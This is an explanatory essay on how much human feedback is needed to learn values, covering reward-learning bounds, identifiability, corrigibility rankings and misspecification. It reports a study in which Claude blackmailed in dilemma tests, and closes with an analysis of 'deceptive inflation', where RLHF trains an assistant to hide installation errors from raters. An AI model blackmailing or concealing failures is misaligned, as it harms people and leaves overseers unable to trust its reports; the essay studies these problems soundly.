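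This answer leaves the bound with little practical importance. A million yes-or-no replies contain at most a million bits, which is a billionth of the pretraining text. Only a small part of the text is about values, but even a very small part could exceed all the feedback a company will ever collect. If pretraining left a model with a million candidate accounts of what people value, and one was right, error-free replies to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify it.

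Nayebi's reply also fits the theorem poorly. Communication complexity counts the bits that agents exchange from a given starting point. What a model has already read is part of that starting point, in either its prior or its private evidence. Pretraining can therefore replace a hard case with an easier one, so the existence of hard cases doesn't show that the problem is still hard after pretraining.

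The information that a model gets easily from pretraining text may still teach it the wrong values. The text contains many accounts of what people value, along with lies, propaganda and stories about murderous machines. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training leaves gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. They think Claude treated the prompt in the dilemma tests as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI character in such a story would. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

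They tried to correct this by adding more training text. In one experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. So pretraining can supply values easily, but developers then have to make sure the model applies the right ones, and the candidate values may differ mainly in situations no one thinks to ask about.

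### Whether ideal agents are the best case

Nayebi argues that practical settings "can only be harder" than one with ideal agents. This is mostly right for learning. If success means estimating Maria's score correctly, a learner with unlimited computing power can do anything a weaker one can. Real people also give inconsistent answers, which raises the number of replies a learner needs.

Honest Bayesians can fail to agree where a less principled assistant would succeed. The reviewer and the assistant with no private evidence repeated 0.82 and 0.68 to each other forever because both were honest Bayesians. A less principled assistant could adopt the reviewer's 0.82 after a single message. Deferring to her like this would be credulous if the question is who will receive an email, but it is what the developer wants if the question is how much she minds.

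Ideal reasoning therefore does not always help agents agree. Even where it does, the claim that agreement is harder for real agents than for ideal ones applies when both face the same objectives. A real assistant learning ordinary values may have an easier task than two ideal agents in the case from Nayebi's proof.

### Whether five names are five objectives

If too many objectives make alignment difficult, an obvious remedy is to use fewer. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: honesty and transparency, care, support for human agency, minimizing harm, and faithfulness to what people intend. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that more capable models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't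 cover.

The five values may amount to more than five objectives (M = 5) in Nayebi's terms, because an objective is a function that gives every state a definite score, and naming a value does not define that function. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care means attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, following the relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. The professional norms alone include those of medicine, law and accounting. Whether care counts as one objective or thousands depends on how much of this the model already understands in the way OpenAI intends.

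Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict. These conflicts by themselves add little to what must be learned. There are only 120 ways to rank five values, so a strict ranking takes seven bits, and a set of relative weights takes four numbers. Most of what must be learned is how to define the five scores, and the Spec still contains many rules for that purpose. Users can explicitly override some of these rules, a model can set aside others when the context calls for it, and several new pages cover context alone.

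Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Counting bits makes this criticism precise. If a model already gives an answer 99% probability, confirming it supplies about 0.014 bits. If the model gives two answers equal probability, learning which is right supplies a full bit, about 70 times as much.

A short list of names can work if each name refers to something the model has already learned. As with any reference to what a model learned in pretraining, the learned concept may differ from the intended one. OpenAI and the model could agree on all five names and still differ about what counts as harm.

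### A short ranked list

Nayebi's own proposal is to stop trying to encode all human values and look for a small set that people can agree on and that is enough for safety. His candidate is corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, he divides it into four safety objectives and places them above the agent's ordinary task:

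1. Defer to humans, by waiting for their approval.
2. Keep the off switch within their reach.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task well.

The agent may never give up any of a higher-ranked objective for a lower-ranked one. Nayebi contrasts this with ordinary RLHF, which combines everything into a single score, so enough success at the task can outweigh a loss of safety. In his design, the reward model from RLHF could supply the task score, with the safety objectives ranked above it.

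Critics doubt that such a ranking would work in an uncertain world. Suppose the off switch stays reachable with probability 0.9999 if the agent sends a report and 0.99999 if it does nothing. An agent with a strict ranking does nothing, however useful the report would be, so the ranking can paralyse it. Finite weights bring back the trade-offs that the ranking was meant to prevent. If keeping the switch reachable counts 1,000 times as much as the task, the difference in probability is worth 0.09 points, and an agent that can gain 0.1 points on the task sends the report.

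Nayebi answers that the safety objectives test a single step and involve no long-range prediction. An agent can always satisfy the first objective by waiting, and the fourth compares the next action with doing nothing. One critic accepted that this works in the formal model, but said the remaining challenge is to build an actual AI system that looks only one step ahead on these objectives. Even a single step can involve uncertainty. For example, deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, but the agent may not know whether there is one.

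Another reader noticed that the list doesn't forbid killing everyone, which would leave nobody to correct the AI system. Nayebi replied that the fourth objective covers this, because killing everyone would remove many future options. When the reader wondered whether something so important should rank higher, Nayebi said it could go under the second objective instead, but that the fourth already makes it a hard constraint in effect. The exchange shows how much the phrase "large or irreversible effects" has to cover, and someone still has to specify which options count, or the agent has to learn it.

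Limiting the list to five objectives also leaves the number of states unchanged. Each objective must still assign the right score in every situation where a mistake would be serious. Nayebi accepts this and recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

Most of what people value is still in the task objective. If Maria's assistant has learned her privacy standards badly, it may ask her to approve an email she would regret sending. Corrigibility gives her a chance to refuse, but she has to notice what is wrong with the email.

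## How many comparisons a learner needs

Counting each reply as a full bit assumes that people never make mistakes. Suppose instead that Maria's replies match her true preference 70% of the time. Each reply then carries 1 − H(0.7) ≈ 0.12 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty that remains after a reply that is correct with probability p. Learning her five standards to within 0.01 took at least 29 replies when they were error-free, and now takes at least about 240.

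Replies carry even less information when the two answers have similar scores. If the scores differ by 0.1 points, a reply carries only 0.0018 bits, and halving the gap divides that by about four. This is why statistical limits usually matter before communication limits do. The general lower bound on agreement grows like log(1/ε), while the number of noisy comparisons usually grows like 1/ε².

### Fitting a linear reward

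The simplest case to analyse is a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer. For a language model, the features could be the numbers in the last layer of the network. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of a learner that fits the weights to n comparisons by maximum likelihood. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

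1. For any choice of weights, the log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability they give to the choices people made. The learner picks the weights that maximize it.
2. With unlimited data, the true weights would win. Let e be the root-mean-square error in the score gaps that some other weights predict. Their log-likelihood would be lower by at least γe²/2, where γ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the gaps that can occur.
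3. With n comparisons, luck can favour the wrong weights. It typically raises their log-likelihood by at most about e√(d/n)/2, because the replies are random and d weights give the randomness d ways to mislead the learner.
4. The weights the learner picks fit the recorded choices at least as well as the true ones. So γe²/2 can't exceed e√(d/n)/2, which means that e is at most about √(d/n)/γ.

To bring the error down to ε, the learner therefore needs a number of comparisons proportional to d/ε². With 1,000 features and a tolerance of 0.1 points, d/ε² is 100,000, but the constant of proportionality makes the actual number larger. The slope is steepest, at 1/4, when the two answers are equally good. Even if every pair is that close, a more exact calculation gives a typical error of 2√(d/n), so the learner needs 400,000 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on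 the √(d/n) rate in general.

If Maria knew her weights, she could state all 1,000 of them to three decimal places in about 10,000 bits. Another decimal place would add about 3,300 bits. A learner that estimates the weights from comparisons needs a hundred times as many comparisons, or 40 million, to make its estimate ten times as precise.

The 1/ε² rate depends on what counts as success. RLHF's penalty for straying from the original model smooths the optimum, so an error of e in the scores lowers the final objective by only about e². If success includes the penalty, on the order of 1/ε comparisons can be enough, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) finds. If the learner only has to pick the best answer, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that the number of comparisons grows like log(1/ε) for a fixed class of models.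 Once the learner can tell the best answer from the second best, it makes no further mistakes, and the chance that it still can't falls exponentially with the amount of data. The rate of that fall depends on the margin between the two answers. If the margin is 0.01 points, the learner still has to measure a gap of 0.01 points, so the constant multiplying log(1/ε) is on the order of 1/0.01².

### Rewards with a wide range

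The factor 1/γ grows like e^R, where R is the largest possible gap between two answers' scores. If scores run from −5 to 5, the gap can be 10, where the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is about 1/22,000. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses this example to show how poor older bounds can be.

When two answers' scores are far apart, the better one wins nearly every comparison. With a gap of 10 points, the worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. With a gap of 12, it wins about once in 163,000. A learner who has seen the better answer win 1,000 times in a row therefore can't tell whether the gap is 10 or 12.

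An assistant that has to write good answers must know which of two good answers is better, but it usually doesn't need to know whether a terrible one is 10 or 12 points worse. The exponential factor therefore seemed avoidable with a better choice of comparisons, although Xie and colleagues had conjectured in 2024 that it might not be.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disproved the conjecture. Its method trains a model to beat a fixed rival, makes the winner the new rival, and repeats this about R times. Almost any answer beats a weak rival, so winning teaches the model little about the best answers. But the model learns enough to gain a constant number of points each round, and after R rounds the rival is good enough to give informative comparisons. The method needs about dR⁷/ε² comparisons if the probability of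 each preference is linear in known features. For R = 10, R⁷ is ten million, whereas an error factor of e^R multiplies the number of comparisons by e^(2R), which is about 485 million.

*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) studies a learner that shows a person two answers in every round. One is the best answer by the learner's current estimate, and the other could be better under some reward function still consistent with the data. The learner's regret measures how far both answers fall short of the truly best one. If the regret in a round is small, both answers are good, so the gap between them is small and the comparison is informative.

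For linear rewards between −B and B, the total regret after T rounds is at most about d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)², where σ′(2B) is the slope of σ at the largest possible reward gap. The first term has no exponential factor, and it dominates once T is large enough. But for 1,000 features and B = 5, the second term is about 10¹⁶, and the first is smaller until T reaches roughly 3 × 10²⁵. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' method has a similar guarantee, also with an exponential factor in a lower-order term. They conclude that preference feedback is as statistically efficient as seeing the rewards directly, which is true in the long run but may take a very large number of rounds. Both results are upper bounds, so the methods may do much better in practice.

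The practical advice is to compare good answers with other good answers. Chen and colleagues tested this by training a language model in two ways. Between the second and third rounds, its win rate against the original model rose from 87% to 91% when both answers came from the current model, and from 87% to 89% when one came from the original model.

### Data that covers what the model will write

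The √(d/n) bound limits the average error on pairs like those in the data. RLHF then trains the model to write answers that score well, and these may be quite different from the answers in the data.

In the example with 400,000 comparisons, suppose that in every pair a feature is present in one answer and absent in the other. If it varies independently of the other features, the learner can estimate its weight to within about 0.003 points. If the feature distinguishes the answers in only one pair in 1,000, the error is about 0.1 points, and for one pair in 100,000 it is about 1 point. If it never distinguishes them, the data gives no information about its weight. Overrating a rare feature barely lowers the reward model's average accuracy, but training a language model on that reward then rewards it for putting the feature into every answer.

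Zhu and colleagues show that this can make maximum likelihood fail however many comparisons there are. In their four-option problem, a policy that picks the option with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 points on average for every n greater than 1. This can happen because maximum likelihood gives an option the highest score the rules allow if it wins the only comparison it appears in.

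A pessimistic learner avoids this by scoring each policy with the least favourable weights still consistent with the data. In the same problem, its loss shrinks like 1/√n. The general bound on its loss is √(d/n) times a coverage term, which is large when the best policy's answers have features that are rare in the data. The RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model is a crude form of pessimism, and Zhu and colleagues see their result as a justification for it.

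Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by a number C, which compares how much the features vary in the target model's answers with how much they vary in the answers people judged. C can be as large as e^(2R), where R here is the maximum distance between the target model's parameters and the original model's. A learner may need C/ε² comparisons if they all come from the original model, but it needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C ln(R/ε) if each batch comes from the latest model.

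| Tolerance ε | All comparisons from the original model | Each batch from the latest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

These figures are for C = 10,000 and R = 5 and ignore constants and the number of features. Updating the model helps because the first batch brings it closer to the target, so its next answers resemble the ones it has to learn about. Poor coverage therefore increases the number of comparisons needed mainly at the start. The result assumes a linear model and people who follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly.

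### Turning preferences into rewards

So far a person judged single answers. Many tasks take a long series of actions, and ordinary reinforcement learning handles these if some program reports a reward for each attempt. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that an interface between the person and the algorithm can supply those rewards:

1. The interface records one attempt by a random policy, to use as a reference. It also keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far.
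2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new attempt, the interface checks whether the functions on its list nearly agree on how much better it is than the reference. If they do, it reports that difference without asking anybody.
3. If they disagree, it asks people to compare the new attempt with the reference many times. It converts the fraction of wins into a score gap, reports the gap, and removes the functions that don't fit.

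The algorithm makes as many attempts as it would with real rewards, but people judge only the attempts that the interface can't yet score. The number of comparisons is at most about d²/(α²g²), where d is the number of features, α is the smallest slope of the curve relating gaps to choices, and g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. For ten features, with α and g both 0.1, that is a million comparisons, ignoring constant factors, even if the algorithm makes a billion attempts. For 1,000 features it is ten billion. Some algorithms also tolerate less error in the rewards as d increases, and for one of these the number of comparisons grows like d³. Wang and colleagues adapt that algorithm to use preferences directly, which reduces the growth from d³ to d.

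The reduction requires that the true reward is on the initial list, the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, the interface has access to the curve, and the curve does not become flat. The last condition is restrictive because comparing everything with a random attempt produces the lopsided comparisons that make α small.

The reduction also fails if people make no mistakes. Suppose one plan always leads to outcome B, while another leads to A or C with equal probability. If a person always picks the better outcome, her choices show that she prefers A to B and B to C, but not which plan she prefers. Noisy choices provide this information, because she picks A over B more often when the difference in value between them is larger. But the learner can use those frequencies only if it knows how they depend on that difference.

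### Choosing the questions

A learner that chooses its questions can sometimes manage with far fewer, as with the heating dial. Ranking 1,000 items, for example, means finding the right one of 1000! possible orders, which takes at least 8,530 error-free comparisons. Standard sorting methods come close to this, and for n items the number grows like n log n. If the comparisons are chosen at random, the learner needs nearly all 499,500 possible pairs, because only a direct comparison can settle the order of two items that are adjacent in the ranking.

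The saving is much larger when preferences depend on only a few features of the items. Jamieson and Nowak showed in 2011 that if each item is a point in d dimensions, and people prefer items closer to some ideal point, only about n^(2d) orders of n items are possible. For 1,000 films described by ten numbers each, that is at most 10⁶⁰ orders, whereas the number of orders without this restriction, 1000!, has 2,568 digits. Their method skips any question whose answer follows from earlier answers. The number of questions it needs to find a typical order grows like d log n, so a few hundred can be enough. The learner must already know each film's position, so the only unknown is the person's ideal point.

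Choosing which questions to ask doesn't help if nothing links the items. If Maria's opinion of each of a million products is unrelated to her opinion of the rest, the learner has to ask about every one. It also doesn't help if the only uncertainty left comes from noise in the replies. A learner needs about 400 independent replies to the same question to measure the gap between two nearly equal answers to within 0.1 points, and about 40,000 to measure it to within 0.01.

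Most reward learning lies between these extremes. Kim and colleagues designed a sampling scheme that selects the most informative prompts and answers in advance. It removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds, but the bound on the number of comparisons still grows like dR²/ε². Choosing questions well can therefore help a learner avoid uninformative data, which may reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of thousands, but it doesn't remove the d/ε² factor.

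### Active learning in practice

The gains in experiments on language models are often modest. Chen and colleagues compared their active exploration method with ordinary direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model and uses whatever answers the model writes. Both methods started from the same model with eight billion parameters and ran for three rounds, and a reward model judged the answers in place of humans. On new prompts of the same kind, the win rates were 73.3% with active exploration and 72.4% without it. On a public benchmark with a different judge, they were 40.1% with it and 36.1% without it.

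Results with human judges can be worse than results with simulated ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a form of active selection in which the learner requests labels for the pairs on which its plausible reward models disagree most. Its main experiments use a perfectly consistent simulated judge. With labels from crowd workers on 12 simulated control tasks, active selection did well on most tasks but very badly on two, which made it look worse than random selection overall. The researchers suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a model of a single judge can't represent. Such a learner can confuse pairs on which people disagree with pairs it hasn't yet learned to judge.

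The theory also gives little information about the networks developers use. Rules for choosing questions typically approximate the reward model as linear near its current estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics, notes that researchers haven't fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks. Most earlier guarantees were for the worst case, but *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives one that adapts to the difficulty of the problem, so an easy set of preferences needs fewer labels.

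### Checking values instead of learning them

Testing whether a learner has the right values can take far fewer questions than teaching it those values. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Value Alignment Verification*, which aims to build something like a driving test for an AI agent.

Suppose ten plans differ in cost and speed, and Maria knows which one is best by her own standards. An agent scores plans by a weighted sum of the two features. It will pick Maria's plan if it prefers that plan to each of the nine others. She could check this with nine questions, but two are enough if she picks the right two. Each answer limits the direction of the agent's weights to one side of a line, and with two features, two of the nine limits always imply the rest. The test doesn't need to find the agent's weights, so the number of questions doesn't depend on how precisely anyone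 could measure them.

This works for agents that act on a fixed reward with known features and that answer truthfully. A reward model automatically answers truthfully, since anyone can run it on any pair of answers, but a language model may not if it detects that it is being tested.

If nobody can write down the right answers in advance, a developer can compare a reward model with people's judgments on random pairs. Estimating the agreement rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 8,000 comparisons if the rate is near 70%, regardless of the number of features. In the earlier example, checking the reward model this way takes a fiftieth of the data needed to fit it. The result holds only for the kind of pairs tested, so the developer has to repeat the test on answers from the trained model.

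### Whether human judgment is a bottleneck

All these bounds shrink as the data grows. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that there is also a floor on the error that more labels can't lower. Cao treats the person as a communication channel with two stages. She first forms a judgment based on what she values, then expresses it as feedback, and each stage passes on a limited number of bits. Let C be the smaller of the two limits, and let M be the number of distinct things she might want. If every wrong guess costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, then the average loss is at least

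1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

For 1,024 possibilities and a capacity of 3 bits, the floor is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The formula doesn't include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't get below the floor.

The proof is a sound, standard use of Fano's inequality, but it applies to a different task from learning someone's values. In Cao's model, a new target is drawn for every sample, so the learner has to identify each target from one piece of feedback and can't use past samples. If Maria's values stay the same and she gives n independent replies, the capacity is nC. At 0.12 bits per comparison, the lower bound on error falls to zero after 76 comparisons.

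The model fits one-off requests better. If a user types a short instruction that could mean any of 1,000 things, and the assistant can't ask what she meant, training on other users' requests helps only to the extent that it makes some meanings more likely than others. The floor would also remain if Maria's first stage distorted her values in the same way every time, because averaging her replies wouldn't remove a systematic bias.

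Cao pairs the floor with an upper bound on the loss and shows that the same capacity limits both. The upper bound contains the term √(K/2m), where m is the number of samples and K measures how far the data moved the learner from its starting point. Cao shows that K is at most about mC on average, with C in natural units. Substituting mC for K gives √(C/2), which doesn't shrink as the data grows. For a capacity of 3 bits, this is just over 1, so the capacity limit gives no useful ceiling in this example, because the loss can never exceed 1.

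### The size of real datasets

Anthropic published about 170,000 human comparisons in 2022, and Meta collected about 1.4 million for its Llama 2 models in 2023. SynPref-40M, which Skywork described in 2025, has 40 million pairs, but AI models labelled most of them with guidance from people.

If people's replies are right 70% of the time, Meta's comparisons contain at most about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. Some counts of pairs also overstate how much information was collected. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had people rank several answers at once and split each ranking into pairs, as Zhu and colleagues describe. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits, even from someone who makes no mistakes.

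With nearly even pairs and a tolerance of 0.1 points, a linear reward needs about 400 comparisons per feature. At that rate, Anthropic's dataset would be enough for 425 features and Meta's for 3,500. A language model with eight billion parameters typically has 4,096 features in its last layer, so fitting a linear reward on them would take 1.6 million comparisons. The larger human datasets are therefore about the right size for fitting a linear reward on top of a finished network, at moderate precision and with good coverage.

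Preference datasets are far too small to estimate each answer's score separately. A chess player's rating is based on many games, but *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that RLHF has about as many answers as comparisons, so a typical answer appears in only one or two. Its score has to be estimated almost entirely from features it shares with other answers.

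Developers usually train the whole network, not just the last layer. If each of eight billion parameters counted as a separate feature, the same formula would give a requirement of 3.2 trillion comparisons. Reward models are useful with about a millionth of that, which suggests that far fewer features have to be learned from people's feedback than there are parameters. This is probably because the network has already learned in pretraining which differences between answers people tend to care about.

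## What feedback leaves undetermined

Sometimes no number of comparisons can single out the right reward, though estimates of how many a learner needs assume that some number would. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an AI system that researchers rewarded for picking up a coin in a video game. When the coin appeared in a new place, the system ignored it and went to the old place. If the coin never moves during training, going to that place and picking up the coin always earn the same reward, so the training data can't show which of the two the researchers want.

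Values are identifiable from a kind of feedback if unlimited feedback of that kind would single them out. Let F(R) list the probability that a person with reward function R would give each possible reply. Unlimited data determine F(R) exactly. If another reward function R′ has the same list, each reply is as likely under R′ as under R, so no amount of this feedback can distinguish them.

Where identifiability fails, high precision has infinite sample complexity, because part of the error remains however much data of the same kind the learner collects. A different kind of data may still help. For example, moving the coin a few times during training would have distinguished the two goals.

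### Which ambiguities matter

A learner seldom needs to know the reward function exactly. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes neither the predicted comparisons nor which answer is best. The added points would matter for a system that could influence what people ask next, because comparing answers to the same prompt never shows whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another.

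*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function go undetected under several kinds of feedback. The table covers two of them, each with unlimited data. In the first, a person compares whole attempts at a task, following the Bradley-Terry rule. In the second, the learner observes a person who takes better actions more often, according to a formula the learner knows.

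| Change to the reward | Can comparisons detect it? | Can behaviour detect it? | Can it change the best policy? | Can it do so in a new environment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the same amount to every attempt's total | No | No | No | No |
| Move reward earlier or later in an attempt, adjusting for delay | No | No | No | Only if people discount delays differently there |
| Shift reward between the possible outcomes of an action, keeping the average | Yes | No | No | Yes |
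| Change the reward for something that can't happen | No | No | No | Yes, if it can happen there |
| Double every reward | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Suppose Maria can walk or take a train that is on time nine days out of ten. Arriving on time is worth 1 point to her and arriving late is worth 0, so the train is worth 0.9 on average. If arriving on time were worth 0 and arriving late were worth 9, the average would also be 0.9. Walking is worth 0.7, so she takes the train either way, and a learner that only watches her travel can't tell the two reward functions apart.

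Then a new timetable makes the train late half the time. Under the true reward function, the train's average value falls to 0.5, so Maria should walk. Under the other, it rises to 4.5 because that function rates arriving late above arriving on time, and an assistant that had learned it would put her on the train. A single kind of comparison, between arriving on time and arriving late, would have ruled out the wrong function.

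Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of moving reward in time, shifting it between outcomes and multiplying it by a positive constant. So if the formula linking rewards to behaviour is right, everything that behaviour leaves undetermined is harmless in the environment where the learner observed that behaviour. The guarantee doesn't carry over to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues show that if an action's outcomes have different probabilities there, the learned function could give that action any average reward.

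More varied data can remove some of this ambiguity. If thorough answers in a dataset are always long, comparisons can't show whether people value thoroughness or length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that a learner can isolate the features that affect the reward, up to a change in how it encodes them, if the data come from settings that differ only in the irrelevant features. The proof also assumes conditions on how the learner represents the answers. To apply the result, developers would have to know that people judge thoroughness the same way in every setting, which the data alone can't establish.

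### When the person may be irrational

All of these results assume a known link between what people value and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the learner has to infer that link as well. They call the link a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all of a person's biases and mistakes.

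Suppose Maria always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Maria's planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What an assistant should bring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent | Choose the drink with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational | Choose the drink with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent | Choose tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

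Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour. Watching Maria in other environments doesn't help here, though it did in the train example. Asking her what she wants doesn't help either, because her answer is more behaviour to explain. An anti-rational Maria who wanted coffee would say she wanted tea.

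If every reward function is possible, no policy guarantees an assistant a small loss. For any policy, there is some reward function under which the assistant loses at least half the largest amount any policy could lose under any reward function. If the choice is between tea and coffee, flipping a coin limits the loss to exactly half that maximum.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue that this doesn't select the right pair:

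1. Any explanation that fits is enough to compute Maria's behaviour. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines turn that program into any of the three explanations. For the competent one, they give a reward of 1 to whatever Maria does and 0 to everything else. All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and how large each mistake is. This probably makes it longer.
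4. Even if the realistic explanation were the shortest, reversing both its planner and its reward function would give another of about the same length. It takes no more code to pick the lowest score than the highest.

The competent explanation is sensible for tea, but applied to Maria's whole life it implies that she has never made a mistake. Separating values from mistakes takes a lot of information. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation has to divide each price into what the person thought the item was worth and what the irrelevant number added.

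Step 3 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple rule for telling values from mistakes. However, program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Step 4 doesn't need the conjecture, and the error it describes, confusing a person's values with their exact opposite, is about as bad as a learner can make.

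To get an answer, the learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody can deduce from observation. The usual one is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value to the person and β is a positive number that measures how reliably they choose well. The Bradley-Terry model applies the same assumption to a choice between two answers. Noisy rationality rules out the anti-rational Maria because β is positive, and it rules out the indifferent Maria because someone who valued both options equally would choose coffee half the time.

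### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Real people aren't noisily rational in exactly this way, so it matters how much harm a small error in this assumption does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

An error in β is harmless. If people choose less reliably than the learner assumes, the learner underestimates every difference between rewards by the same factor and still ranks all policies correctly. In RLHF, the effect is like strengthening the penalty for departing from the original model, and developers can adjust that penalty.

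An error in the discount rate can be much worse. Suppose a cabin's guests always stay for one day. Take any reward function, add 90 points for arriving at the cabin and subtract 100 points for leaving. For someone who values tomorrow's points at 90% of today's, the changes cancel out and don't affect behaviour. The same is true of 90,000 and 100,000 points. A learner that assumes a rate of 90% therefore can't rule out a reward function with the larger changes. If Maria's rate is really 89%, that function gives each visit an extra 1,000 points, and an assistant planning with the correct rate might send her to the cabin at every opportunity.

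Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the error in the rate is. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Any error in the rate, or in the learner's beliefs about what actions lead to, allows a distance of about 0.5.

No continuous model of behaviour is robust to small disturbances in general, either. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 50.25% of the time when they differ by 0.01 points. A habit that shifts the person's choices by half a percentage point toward the worse option makes the learner infer the opposite preference. This error matters little if the person cares much more about other things. But Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the overall size of the rewards, so if all the person's preferences are this weak, the learner counts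 as having misunderstood the person completely.

These are worst cases. Nothing in particular would lead an ordinary learner to choose a reward function that gives 90,000 points for visiting a cabin, and excluding such functions in advance might restore a guarantee, provided the true reward function isn't excluded too. The theorems also concern behaviour over time, whereas a person comparing two finished answers reveals preferences without having to plan, so errors about discounting are less likely to matter.

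There is some evidence on less extreme errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors. The paper also cites work by Freedman and colleagues on learners that are wrong about which options a person had. If Maria drinks coffee because the kitchen has run out of tea, a learner that assumes tea was available infers that she prefers coffee. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them by hand, and ran into serious practical difficulties.

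### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who rate an AI system's work often can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The rater sees only a log. An empty log could mean that the assistant skipped the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the errors.

Suppose the installation works half the time and is worth 10 points when it does. A visible failure is worth −6, and a hidden one is worth −8 because it is harder to fix. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0. The rater therefore values an empty log at −0.8.

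| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average value to the rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.8 |
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 4.6 |

RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF with unlimited data maximizes how good the results look to the rater, so more comparisons only make the estimate of the 4.6 more precise. RLHF stops training the assistant to hide errors only if the rater thinks more than 75% of empty logs mean a hidden failure.

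Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating how well it did. A doctoral student does this by spending a whole weekly meeting on what they did last week, which leaves no time to plan the next week. When what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any suboptimal policy that RLHF selects over the best one must show at least one of these two problems.

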